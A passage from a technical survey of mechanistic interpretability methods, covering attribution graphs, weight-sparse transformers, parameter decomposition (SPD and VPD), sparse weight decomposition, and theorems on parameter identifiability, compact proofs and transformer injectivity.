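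No reply appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The August study responds to the argument by Makou and colleagues that different circuits may carry out the same computation. It checked whether circuits got the same examples right, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.015, so the circuits do not seem interchangeable. This is convincing for the smaller circuits, but among circuits that are right about 95% of the time, a low kappa mostly means that their few errors fall on different examples, which is weaker evidence of different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues also varied far less, keeping one search method and changing only the tokens, so both results could be correct. The August study covers only one model and one task, and a repeat on Pythia-160m was planned but not yet run.

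### Attribution graphs

An attention head or MLP usually does many unrelated things, so a circuit made of such large parts can be hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built circuits from transcoder features instead. An attribution graph shows how these features lead to one output on one prompt. The method has five steps:

1. Replace the network's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder trained to predict their outputs. In an 18-layer model, the largest such replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts.
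2. Run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Hold these fixed in the replacement, along with the network's rescaling factors.
3. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. The replacement's output now matches the original exactly on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is simply the first feature's activation times a weight.
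5. Remove the least influential features and connections, and group similar features by hand.

For example, if a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 to that feature's input. If a "capital" feature contributes 2 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total input is 5.5. The error term's share of that total is the part the graph can't explain.

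Step 5 typically cuts the number of features tenfold while losing about 20% of the explanation. The remaining graph may still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph shows one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the first path, they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, after which the model answered "Sacramento".

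Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that attribution graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common those mechanisms are. Anthropic made the method available for other models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

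### What the graph describes

An attribution graph describes the replacement, so it describes the original network only as far as the two agree. The exact match in step 3 is not evidence that they agree, because the error terms guarantee that match. Suppose a network computes x² and its replacement computes 5x. At x = 4, the network gives 16 and the replacement gives 20, so an error term of −4 makes them match. If x then changes to 6 and the error term stays at −4, the network gives 36 but the replacement gives 26.

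Researchers therefore compare how the two models respond to changes. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original model and measured the effect on later features. The size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. They also made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

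The checks on individual examples are also less strict than they may seem. Researchers usually change several features at once and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. They also keep attention fixed, as in the graph. The procedure itself guarantees that some of the predicted effects on other features will appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

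Holding attention fixed also leaves out a large part of the explanation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Error terms can hide a mechanism too. When a user asked for malware in oddly capitalised text, the graph at those words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the reason for the model's refusal couldn't be traced.

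A third problem comes from the cross-layer design. In one example, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening each other. The cross-layer version combines the repeated features, which makes the graph shorter and easier to read but hides this process. If the original network works this way, the shorter graph is less faithful to it.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

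In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained networks whose circuits are easier to find. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to very few others.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed accuracy while the rest of the model was held at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall prediction error.

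The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes, such as single neurons, and 9 connections, each of which is a single weight. It works in two steps:

1. The first MLP computes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first number as a key to find the opening mark, and copies the second number to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

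Keeping only the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and deleting only the circuits severely damaged it, so in this sense the circuits are sufficient and necessary. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that holding components at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. With two open brackets, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with the whole network running. This is much stronger evidence than a good score on the original task, because the mistake on new inputs was predicted from the circuit.

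The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce leading models, and they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

How much the method can reveal about ordinary, dense models depends on whether they use similar circuits. There is some evidence that they do, since dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an existing dense one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar test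 on another task had a weaker effect.

These results show that a direction found in the sparse model can steer the dense one, but not that the dense model computes the answer with the same circuit. Like a transcoder, a bridged sparse model is a replacement. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, gives a reason for caution because it found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time in sparse models but not in dense ones. To explain a dense model's weights, researchers would first have to divide them into more meaningful pieces.

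## Splitting a network's parameters into parts

Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix of an ordinary dense network into simpler matrices that add up to the original, in the hope that each one does a small, identifiable job.

Dictionaries describe activations rather than the mechanism that produces them. Even a transcoder can match an MLP's output by a method the MLP couldn't use, because the transcoder is a much wider network. Splitting a weight matrix into parts avoids this problem, because any combination of the parts is a matrix of the same shape that can be put back into the network. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that working with the original weights should also make it easier to edit a model precisely and to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar text. The same method works for both attention and MLPs, which researchers have struggled to achieve with dictionaries of activations.

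### Four requirements

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, with a reading direction v and a writing direction u. Like an activation, a matrix can be split in many ways. For example, the matrix that leaves every two-number activation unchanged equals both of these sums:

(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ

½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

If the network's activations are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), each input needs one piece from the first sum but both pieces from the second. Bushnaq and colleagues use this kind of difference to choose between decompositions. They look for pieces that meet four requirements:

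1. The pieces sum to the original parameters.
2. The network needs only a few of them for any one input.
3. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

A weaker version of requirement 3 would check only the result of removing all the unneeded pieces at once. Two kinds of bad decomposition would pass this test.

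Two pieces of a network can cancel each other out. Suppose the network gives a word a score of 10, and two of the pieces contribute +5 and −5 to it. Removing both leaves the score at 10, so the weaker test counts both as unneeded. But removing only the +5 piece lowers the score to 5, and removing only the −5 piece raises it to 15. Because some combinations of removals change the score, the stricter test counts both pieces as needed. The difference matters to anyone who reads an explanation that omits both pieces and then edits one of them.

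Suppose a network computes y = 3x, and the only inputs are x = 1 and x = 2. Someone could split the weight into three pieces: a 3 used only on x = 1, a 3 used only on x = 2, and a −3 used on neither. The pieces sum to 3, each input requires only one of them, and every output is correct. In a large network, the same trick would use one made-up piece per input, chosen to give the right output for that input. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody would have to look inside the network to do this. The pieces would form a lookup table of the network's outputs, with no information about how the network computes them.

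The trick fails when pieces can be removed in any combination. On x = 1, the second and third pieces are supposedly unneeded, so keeping either one should still give the right answer, 3. But keeping the second and not the third gives (3 + 3) × 1 = 6, and keeping the third and not the second gives (3 − 3) × 1 = 0.

The stricter requirement also lets us combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains one sentence and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still give the right output for both. In the lookup table, combining the pieces for x = 1 and x = 2 gives 6 on x = 1.

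However, the requirement doesn't guarantee a unique answer when a network has redundant pieces. If either of two pieces is enough for a behaviour, a decomposition can meet the requirement by marking only one of them as needed, and it can be either one.

### From attributions to adversarial masks

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. Each piece was as large as the whole network. APD used gradients to estimate how much each piece contributed to an output, ran the network with only the k most important pieces, and trained those pieces to reproduce the original output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with APD: it takes too much memory, researchers have to guess k in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to importance.

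Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses rank-one pieces that each belong to a single matrix. For the small transformer, storing 38,912 of these pieces takes about 121 million numbers, while storing the same number of pieces the size of the network would take more than a trillion.

SPD also replaces k with a learned value for each piece on each input, its causal importance g. A value of 1 means that the network needs the piece, and 0 means that removing it should make no difference. Small auxiliary networks predict these values. To test the predictions, SPD multiplies each piece by a mask

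m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g = 1, the mask is always 1 and the whole piece stays. If g = 0, the mask equals r, so any fraction of the piece may remain. Training adjusts the pieces and the predictions until the masked network gives nearly the same output as the original. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two that APD could hardly decompose.

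Random sampling seldom produces the worst combination of masks. With the +5 and −5 pieces, random masks change the score by about 2 (one standard deviation), while the worst masks change it by 5. With 100 such pairs, the typical change is about 20 and the worst is 500. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model with random masks alone, they could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

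Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds a search for the most damaging masks. Gradient ascent adjusts the r values to push the output as far as possible from the original, while training makes the pieces more resistant. VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ

where Δ is a remainder that makes the sum exact. Its importance is always 0, so the network has to work without it. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

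The loss has five terms. Three measure or penalise the pieces directly, and the other two compare outputs using KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ (0 if they are identical).

| Loss term | What it penalises | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder | The squared size of Δ | The pieces sum to the original |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all pieces and tokens | Few pieces per input |
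| Random masks | KL divergence with random r | Removal in any combination |
| Adversarial masks | KL divergence with the most damaging r found | Removal in any combination |
| Frequency | Pieces that many tokens need | Simplicity |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the importance term behaves increasingly like a count of the pieces in use.

The frequency term is necessary because a single rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated jobs. Suppose one piece writes u when it detects v₁, and another writes the same u when it detects v₂. Their sum, u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, is also rank-one. If each job comes up on 500 different tokens, the importance term totals 1,000 whether the jobs are merged or separate. For a piece that n tokens fully need, the frequency term is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n), which is about 9,967 for the merged piece and 8,969 for the two separate pieces combined,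 so training favours keeping them separate.

### How well the pieces reproduce a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces and left the vocabulary table whole. Only about 10,000 of the pieces were used, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero at each token position. A standard exact method such as singular value decomposition would split the same matrices into up to 18,432 pieces, nearly all of them active on every token.

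The original model's loss was 2.71. The decomposed model's loss depends on which pieces it keeps. The last column gives the pretraining compute recovered, which here means the share of the original training run that the original model needed to reach the decomposed model's loss.

| Pieces kept, always without Δ | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
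| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82% figure shows that little of the model is left in Δ, but it doesn't measure sparsity, because every piece is switched on. The average of 205 pieces per token applies to the third row, where the model recovers 11.8% of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results with the 10% that a sparse autoencoder recovered on GPT-4. VPD replaced almost the whole model and the autoencoder only one layer, which is in VPD's favour. However, the two models differ so much in size and training that the percentages are only loosely comparable.

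The low figures are partly deliberate. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily train directly for almost perfect results in the rows that keep only important pieces. But that would reward the kind of cheating that the lookup table illustrates.

The adversarial test is harder to pass. After a 20-step search for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 1.35 with 40 steps, 3.84 with 80, 25.3 with 160 and 40.2 with 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces makes the model confidently wrong, and the decomposition meets requirement 3 only against a fairly weak search.

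However, perfect resistance may be the wrong goal. Suppose 1,000 unused pieces each add noise to a score, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, so that together they cancel out. A search that removes all the negative ones changes the score by 5, although no piece was doing anything useful. To make exploiting noise this way harder, the evaluation uses the same masks for every text in a batch. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance is enough, and suggest judging it by the removals that people are likely to want in practice.

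An example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows why the choice of test matters for circuits. After the text "< u , v", the original model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention pieces in the second layer lowers this to 0.015, so the model relies on them. They also removed these pieces from a circuit they had found for this prediction. The probability stayed at about 1 when everything outside the circuit was switched off, which would suggest that the pieces don't matter, but it fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks on the rest of the model. A search that didn't use adversarial masks found a circuit of 14 pieces that predicts the bracket correctly by itself but fails completely under adversarial masks.

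### Do the pieces have readable roles?

Many pieces are active on recognisable kinds of text, such as coordinating conjunctions or opening brackets. To measure this, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several passages on which a piece was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. When very small importance values were ignored, the model did about as well with VPD's pieces as with the features of ordinary transcoders.

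The method adds most to the study of attention. Earlier work usually treated each head as a unit, but nearly all the query and key pieces in the second layer are spread over several heads. One query piece and one key piece in that layer, each important on more than 96% of tokens, together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces changed attention very little. Examining one head at a time would have split this behaviour into several partial ones.

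### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs with them at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did, whether the researchers counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP output or total parameters in use.

But these transcoders were trained to reproduce activations one layer at a time, whereas VPD was trained on the model's final output, which the comparison measured. When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD's advantage disappeared. For example, transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

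The retrained transcoders did well only on the kind of input they had trained on, which was either the original model's residual stream or a stream that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much each method increased the loss.

| Method | Original stream | Stream with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
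| Transcoders trained on a stream with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder that had learned what its MLP computes would do about equally well in both columns. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on a stream with errors learn partly to compensate for one another's mistakes. The comparison is good evidence that VPD's pieces are closer to the model's own computation than transcoders are, even though the best transcoders predict text better in the setting they were trained for.

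VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of pieces. Between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces were in use each time (counted slightly differently here), while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. Requirement 3 predicts this, because unneeded fragments of a split piece would interfere when switched back on.

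A second test of splitting is less convincing. In it, 57.0% of a small transcoder's features had more than one close match in a larger transcoder, compared with 2.7% of pieces for VPD. But a piece with no close match also counts as unsplit, and VPD's pieces often differ between runs with different random seeds. The average similarity between a writing direction and its closest match in another run was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means identical. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81, and transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, there is little reason to call any single piece "the" mechanism, however well it passes the other tests.

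### Rewriting emoticons by hand

If researchers know a piece's reading and writing directions, they can change what it does without any training. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model write every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The change couldn't apply to every colon, since colons have many other uses.

They found six pieces in the third layer's MLP that are active on the first character of an emoticon but rarely elsewhere, even where the same character appears. They replaced one piece's writing direction u with −αe, where e is the direction for the token "o" in the vocabulary table and α sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because v·h is negative on emoticons. With α = 3 and v·h = −2, for example, the edited piece adds 6e to the residual stream, which makes "o" more likely. In effect, the edit steers the model toward "o" only when the piece detects an emoticon.

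The edit worked, but it also changed other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured these side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on text from the whole dataset where the piece was unimportant. They compared the edit with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, which they had trained both to predict "o" and to keep predictions on neighbouring tokens unchanged. With 10 training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but larger ones across the dataset. With 947 examples, its side effects were smaller in both places.

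They call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated pieces. They also measured success only on tokens where the chosen piece was active, so the result doesn't show how many emoticons the edit missed. Since the edit overwrites the original writing direction, its success supports the claim about when the piece is active, but not any claim about what the piece wrote before the edit. The approach may be most useful when there are too few labelled examples for fine-tuning.

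### What the decomposition leaves unexplained

The model is tiny by current standards, and the method takes a lot of compute. The network that predicts causal importance is an eight-layer transformer whose published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Researchers depend on this network to identify which pieces matter, although it isn't part of the explanation. They would probably need a larger one for a larger model.

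A list of pieces also doesn't explain what happens when their outputs meet at a neuron. Suppose one piece contributes 2 to a neuron's input and another contributes −3, and the neuron replaces negative totals with zero. The neuron outputs 0, but with the first piece alone it would output 2. The effect of one piece can therefore depend on all the others that feed the same neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues use attribution graphs to trace how strongly pieces influence each other, but the graphs don't describe the functions that connect the pieces. In a preliminary check, most pairs of pieces in an MLP interacted weakly, while a few pieces interacted with almost all the others.

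Researchers also have no agreed measure of simplicity. VPD favours rank-one pieces that are needed for few tokens, but Bushnaq and colleagues regard both properties as proxies for a short description of the computation, which is their actual goal. A mechanism can also span several matrices, so some pieces have to be grouped afterwards. Their method groups pieces that are important at the same token position, so it would miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions.

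### Describing one weight at a time

In models trained to have very few nonzero weights, researchers may be able to explain each weight directly, without decomposition. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests this by setting one weight to zero and finding the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short programs to try to specify when the weight matters.

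A program scores well if the weight is useful on the tokens the program selects and useless on all others. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. Restoring the weight only on the selected tokens lowers the loss to 2.001, which removes 90% of the increase. Restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss to 2.009, which removes 10%. The score is the smaller of the first fraction and one minus the second, here 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best program scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of all tokens.

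On ten samples of new text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 9.6% in another reliably passed the test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which doesn't match these results. Using a different language model in a simpler version of the test changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

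The descriptions can be more precise than a label for a neuron. For example, one neuron in a sparse model was active mainly on numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights had separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and they rarely involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens. Removing weights one at a time can also miss any weight whose removal is compensated for by other parts of the network.

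The results for dense models fit the idea that their individual weights are the wrong units, but they don't prove it. Removing a single weight from a dense model usually has so little effect that a simple role would be hard to detect with this test, even if the weight had one.

### Splitting a matrix into two sparse ones

A cheaper alternative to VPD gives up some of its requirements. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W by a product AB in which most entries of both A and B are zero. Each column of A, paired with the matching row of B, forms a rank-one piece that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method limits the total number of nonzero entries and minimises the average of

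‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of activations h. It doesn't need a second network to predict importance.

For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, Yan and colleagues' method needed 16,384 tokens of text to get within 0.001 of the original loss, using half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix. Transcoders needed about 2 million tokens to do as well. The method also worked on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, which is about 400 times the size of the model that VPD decomposed.

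Replacing all 48 matrices in GPT-2 Small was harder because the errors accumulated, raising the loss to 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch on 140 times as much text had about the same loss, although this comparison leaves out the text used to train GPT-2 itself. The further training also weakens the link to the original weights, so it is less certain that circuits in the adjusted model are also in GPT-2.

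On tasks such as the Mary and John sentences, these pieces gave circuits with fewer connections than transcoders or a version of VPD did. This is partly because the method limits the number of connections, which is also Yan and colleagues' measure of circuit size. They also tested exact products of dense matrices, which needed more connections, so rewriting the matrix as a product is not enough on its own.

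They also report that VPD with its original objective never matched the original GPT-2 matrix closely enough for a fair comparison. However, the version they describe multiplies each piece by its predicted importance, and they don't mention random or adversarial masks, so it is a poor test of the full method.

Yan and colleagues also edited GPT-2's original weights by hand, using one piece's reading direction to make the model favour "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". For a similar improvement, this edit affected seven unrelated prompts less than LoRA did. An edit based directly on the activation from that prompt did better still, so the decomposition wasn't necessary for this change.

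Sparse weight decomposition splits a matrix into pieces that each have few connections and that add up to roughly the original. But its training doesn't ensure that the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination. Yan and colleagues say that the pieces may change with the sample of text, the starting values and the number of nonzero entries allowed, and that the resulting circuits shouldn't be taken as unique or complete.

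## What can be proved about each kind of claim

An experiment can show that one explanation of a network fits, but it rarely rules out every other explanation. A theorem can sometimes rule them out, or prove that nothing can. But each theorem rests on assumptions that real language models often don't satisfy.

### Does behaviour determine the parameters?

Suppose someone can see everything a network outputs but nothing inside it. In a ReLU network, each neuron outputs its total input, or zero if that total is negative. Two changes to the parameters never affect what such a network does. One is reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections. The other is multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c, because

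(1/c) × ReLU(c × z) = ReLU(z)

A neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 therefore has the same effect on the network's output as one with weights of 4 and 1.5.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that these two changes are often the only ambiguity. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces, and its slope changes where a neuron switches on or off. For a neuron in the first layer, the switching points form a straight line (in higher dimensions, a hyperplane), and the equation of that line gives the neuron's weights up to scale. The line for a second-layer neuron bends wherever it crosses a first-layer line. Take a neuron whose total input is

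2 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1

Where y is positive, the neuron switches at y = 1 if x is negative and along y = 1 − 2x if x is positive. We can infer from the size of the bend at x = 0 that the first weight is twice the second. Repeating this layer by layer recovers the whole network.

The proof assumes that the slope changes at every switch and that the lines of connected neurons cross. It also excludes some networks, but a random network has probability zero of being one of them. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding used only queries to the network to recover the first layer of networks with two to four layers and the second layer of two-layer networks.

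Not every ReLU network meets the assumptions, and some have further ambiguities. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) gives conditions under which behaviour on only some of the inputs is enough to identify the parameters. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that whenever the input and hidden layers have at least two units each, behaviour determines the parameters throughout a whole region of parameter settings. But it also constructs regions where behaviour doesn't determine them even though no neuron can be removed without changing the function, so removing redundant neurons doesn't guarantee identifiability.

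Most language models don't use ReLU. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) explains that rescaling changes the function when neurons use GELU, a smooth alternative. With SwiGLU, another common design, rescaling preserves the function on only one of the two paths into each neuron.

Attention has a larger ambiguity. The attention scores depend only on the product QKᵀ of the query and key matrices, and for any invertible matrix G,

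(QG)(KG⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QKᵀ

The coordinates of a query can be mixed freely without changing an attention layer's behaviour, as long as the key compensates, so a claim about what a query's fifth coordinate means doesn't describe that behaviour. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), the only other ways to change the weights of a standard attention layer without position information and keep its behaviour the same are a similar mixing for values and outputs and reordering the heads, apart from a negligible set of exceptions. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a similar result for grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values.

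Identifiability is harder to prove for stacks of attention layers. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still called it an open problem for deep non-linear attention. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, has since solved a simplified case with one head per layer and no MLPs, residual stream or masking of later tokens. Each layer replaces every token's vector with a weighted average. With softmax, the usual way of turning scores into weights, the network's behaviour almost always determines each layer's scores and the combined effect of all the value matrices.

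The proof starts with identical tokens. Averaging identical vectors leaves them unchanged, so the output gives the combined value matrix. Konda then moves two tokens slightly apart, to m + εz and m − εz. The first layer shifts their average by an amount proportional to ε² and shrinks the gap between them to order ε³. The second layer therefore shifts the average by about (ε³)² = ε⁶, the third by ε¹⁸ and the fourth by ε⁵⁴. Because each layer's effect first appears at a different power of ε, Konda can work out each layer's scores in turn.

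With ε = 0.1, however, the fourth layer's effect is on the order of 10⁻⁵⁴, far too small to detect with ordinary computer arithmetic. Konda notes that the proof gives no numerically stable way to recover the scores. Some exceptions also remain even with unlimited precision. If one layer's scores are all zero, that layer gives every token the same average, so the scores in later layers have no effect.

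Interpretability researchers usually have the weights already, so the theorems are mainly useful for showing which claims about weights are meaningful. A meaningful claim stays true under any reordering, rescaling or mixing of the parameters that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Identifiable parameters do not guarantee that hidden features can be interpreted, although Bona-Pellissier and colleagues say they do. The small XOR network with 85 perfect circuits had known, fixed weights, and its explanation still wasn't unique.

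### Proving that a network does its job

A correct explanation of a network should make it easier to prove that the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using a one-layer, one-head transformer without MLPs that should output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 copies, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and tried to prove statements of the form "this network's accuracy is at least b".

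Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out the algorithm. The attention head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, and it copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers in the input hardly matters.

Because attention takes a weighted average, the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on every such sequence that can be built from an input's numbers, it is right on that input. Even shorter proofs handle all sufficiently small numbers together and replace the matrix of attention scores with a rank-one matrix that depends on the size of the number.

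The proof must hold even when every part that the explanation leaves out takes its worst possible value. This is a stricter version of the adversarial masks in parameter decomposition, because the search for those masks can miss bad cases that a proof has to cover.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
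| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less compute than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The refinement in the last row avoids combining worst cases that can't occur together. For example, if y is either 0 or 10, the minimum of y is 0 and the minimum of −y is −10. Adding these minimums gives −10, but y + (−y) is always 0. Knowing which terms depend mainly on which token lets the proof avoid much of this loss with almost no extra compute.

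Gross and colleagues also compared networks using the same type of proof. The bound tended to be tighter when a network's matrix of attention scores was closer to rank one, so the tightness of the bound can serve as a grade for the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any causal explanation and lists two follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025.

The main obstacle is unexplained noise. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and replacing that product with a rank-one matrix causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. More layers would make this worse. If the worst-case error triples at each layer, a bound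 of 0.001 grows to about 59 after ten layers, even if the actual errors mostly cancel.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel, and they suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour. That seems necessary for language models, which have many layers as well as MLPs and normalisation. Someone would also have to define a correct answer formally, which is easy for "the largest of four numbers" and very hard for a conversation. Even a short, tight proof shows only that a mechanism is enough to guarantee the behaviour, and a backup mechanism might guarantee it too.

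### Different prompts give different hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer almost never loses information about its prompt, even though normalisation and attention can both map different vectors to the same one. With probability 1, any two different prompts up to the maximum length give different final vectors at their last token. The proof assumes that all the network's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that GELU has and ReLU lacks. It also assumes that training starts from random parameters and runs for a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

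For two prompts s and s′, let r be that final vector and define

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide when their vectors are equal, which means D(θ) = 0. D is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of parameters for which the vectors differ, so D isn't zero everywhere, and random parameters have zero probability of landing in the set where it is. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but almost never flattens it to zero volume. Because there are finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once.

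A search for collisions, where different prompts produce the same vector, compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts in each of six language models and found none. A second search, in two of the models, took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and tried every possible next token after each. It compared over 343 billion pairs per model and also found no collisions.

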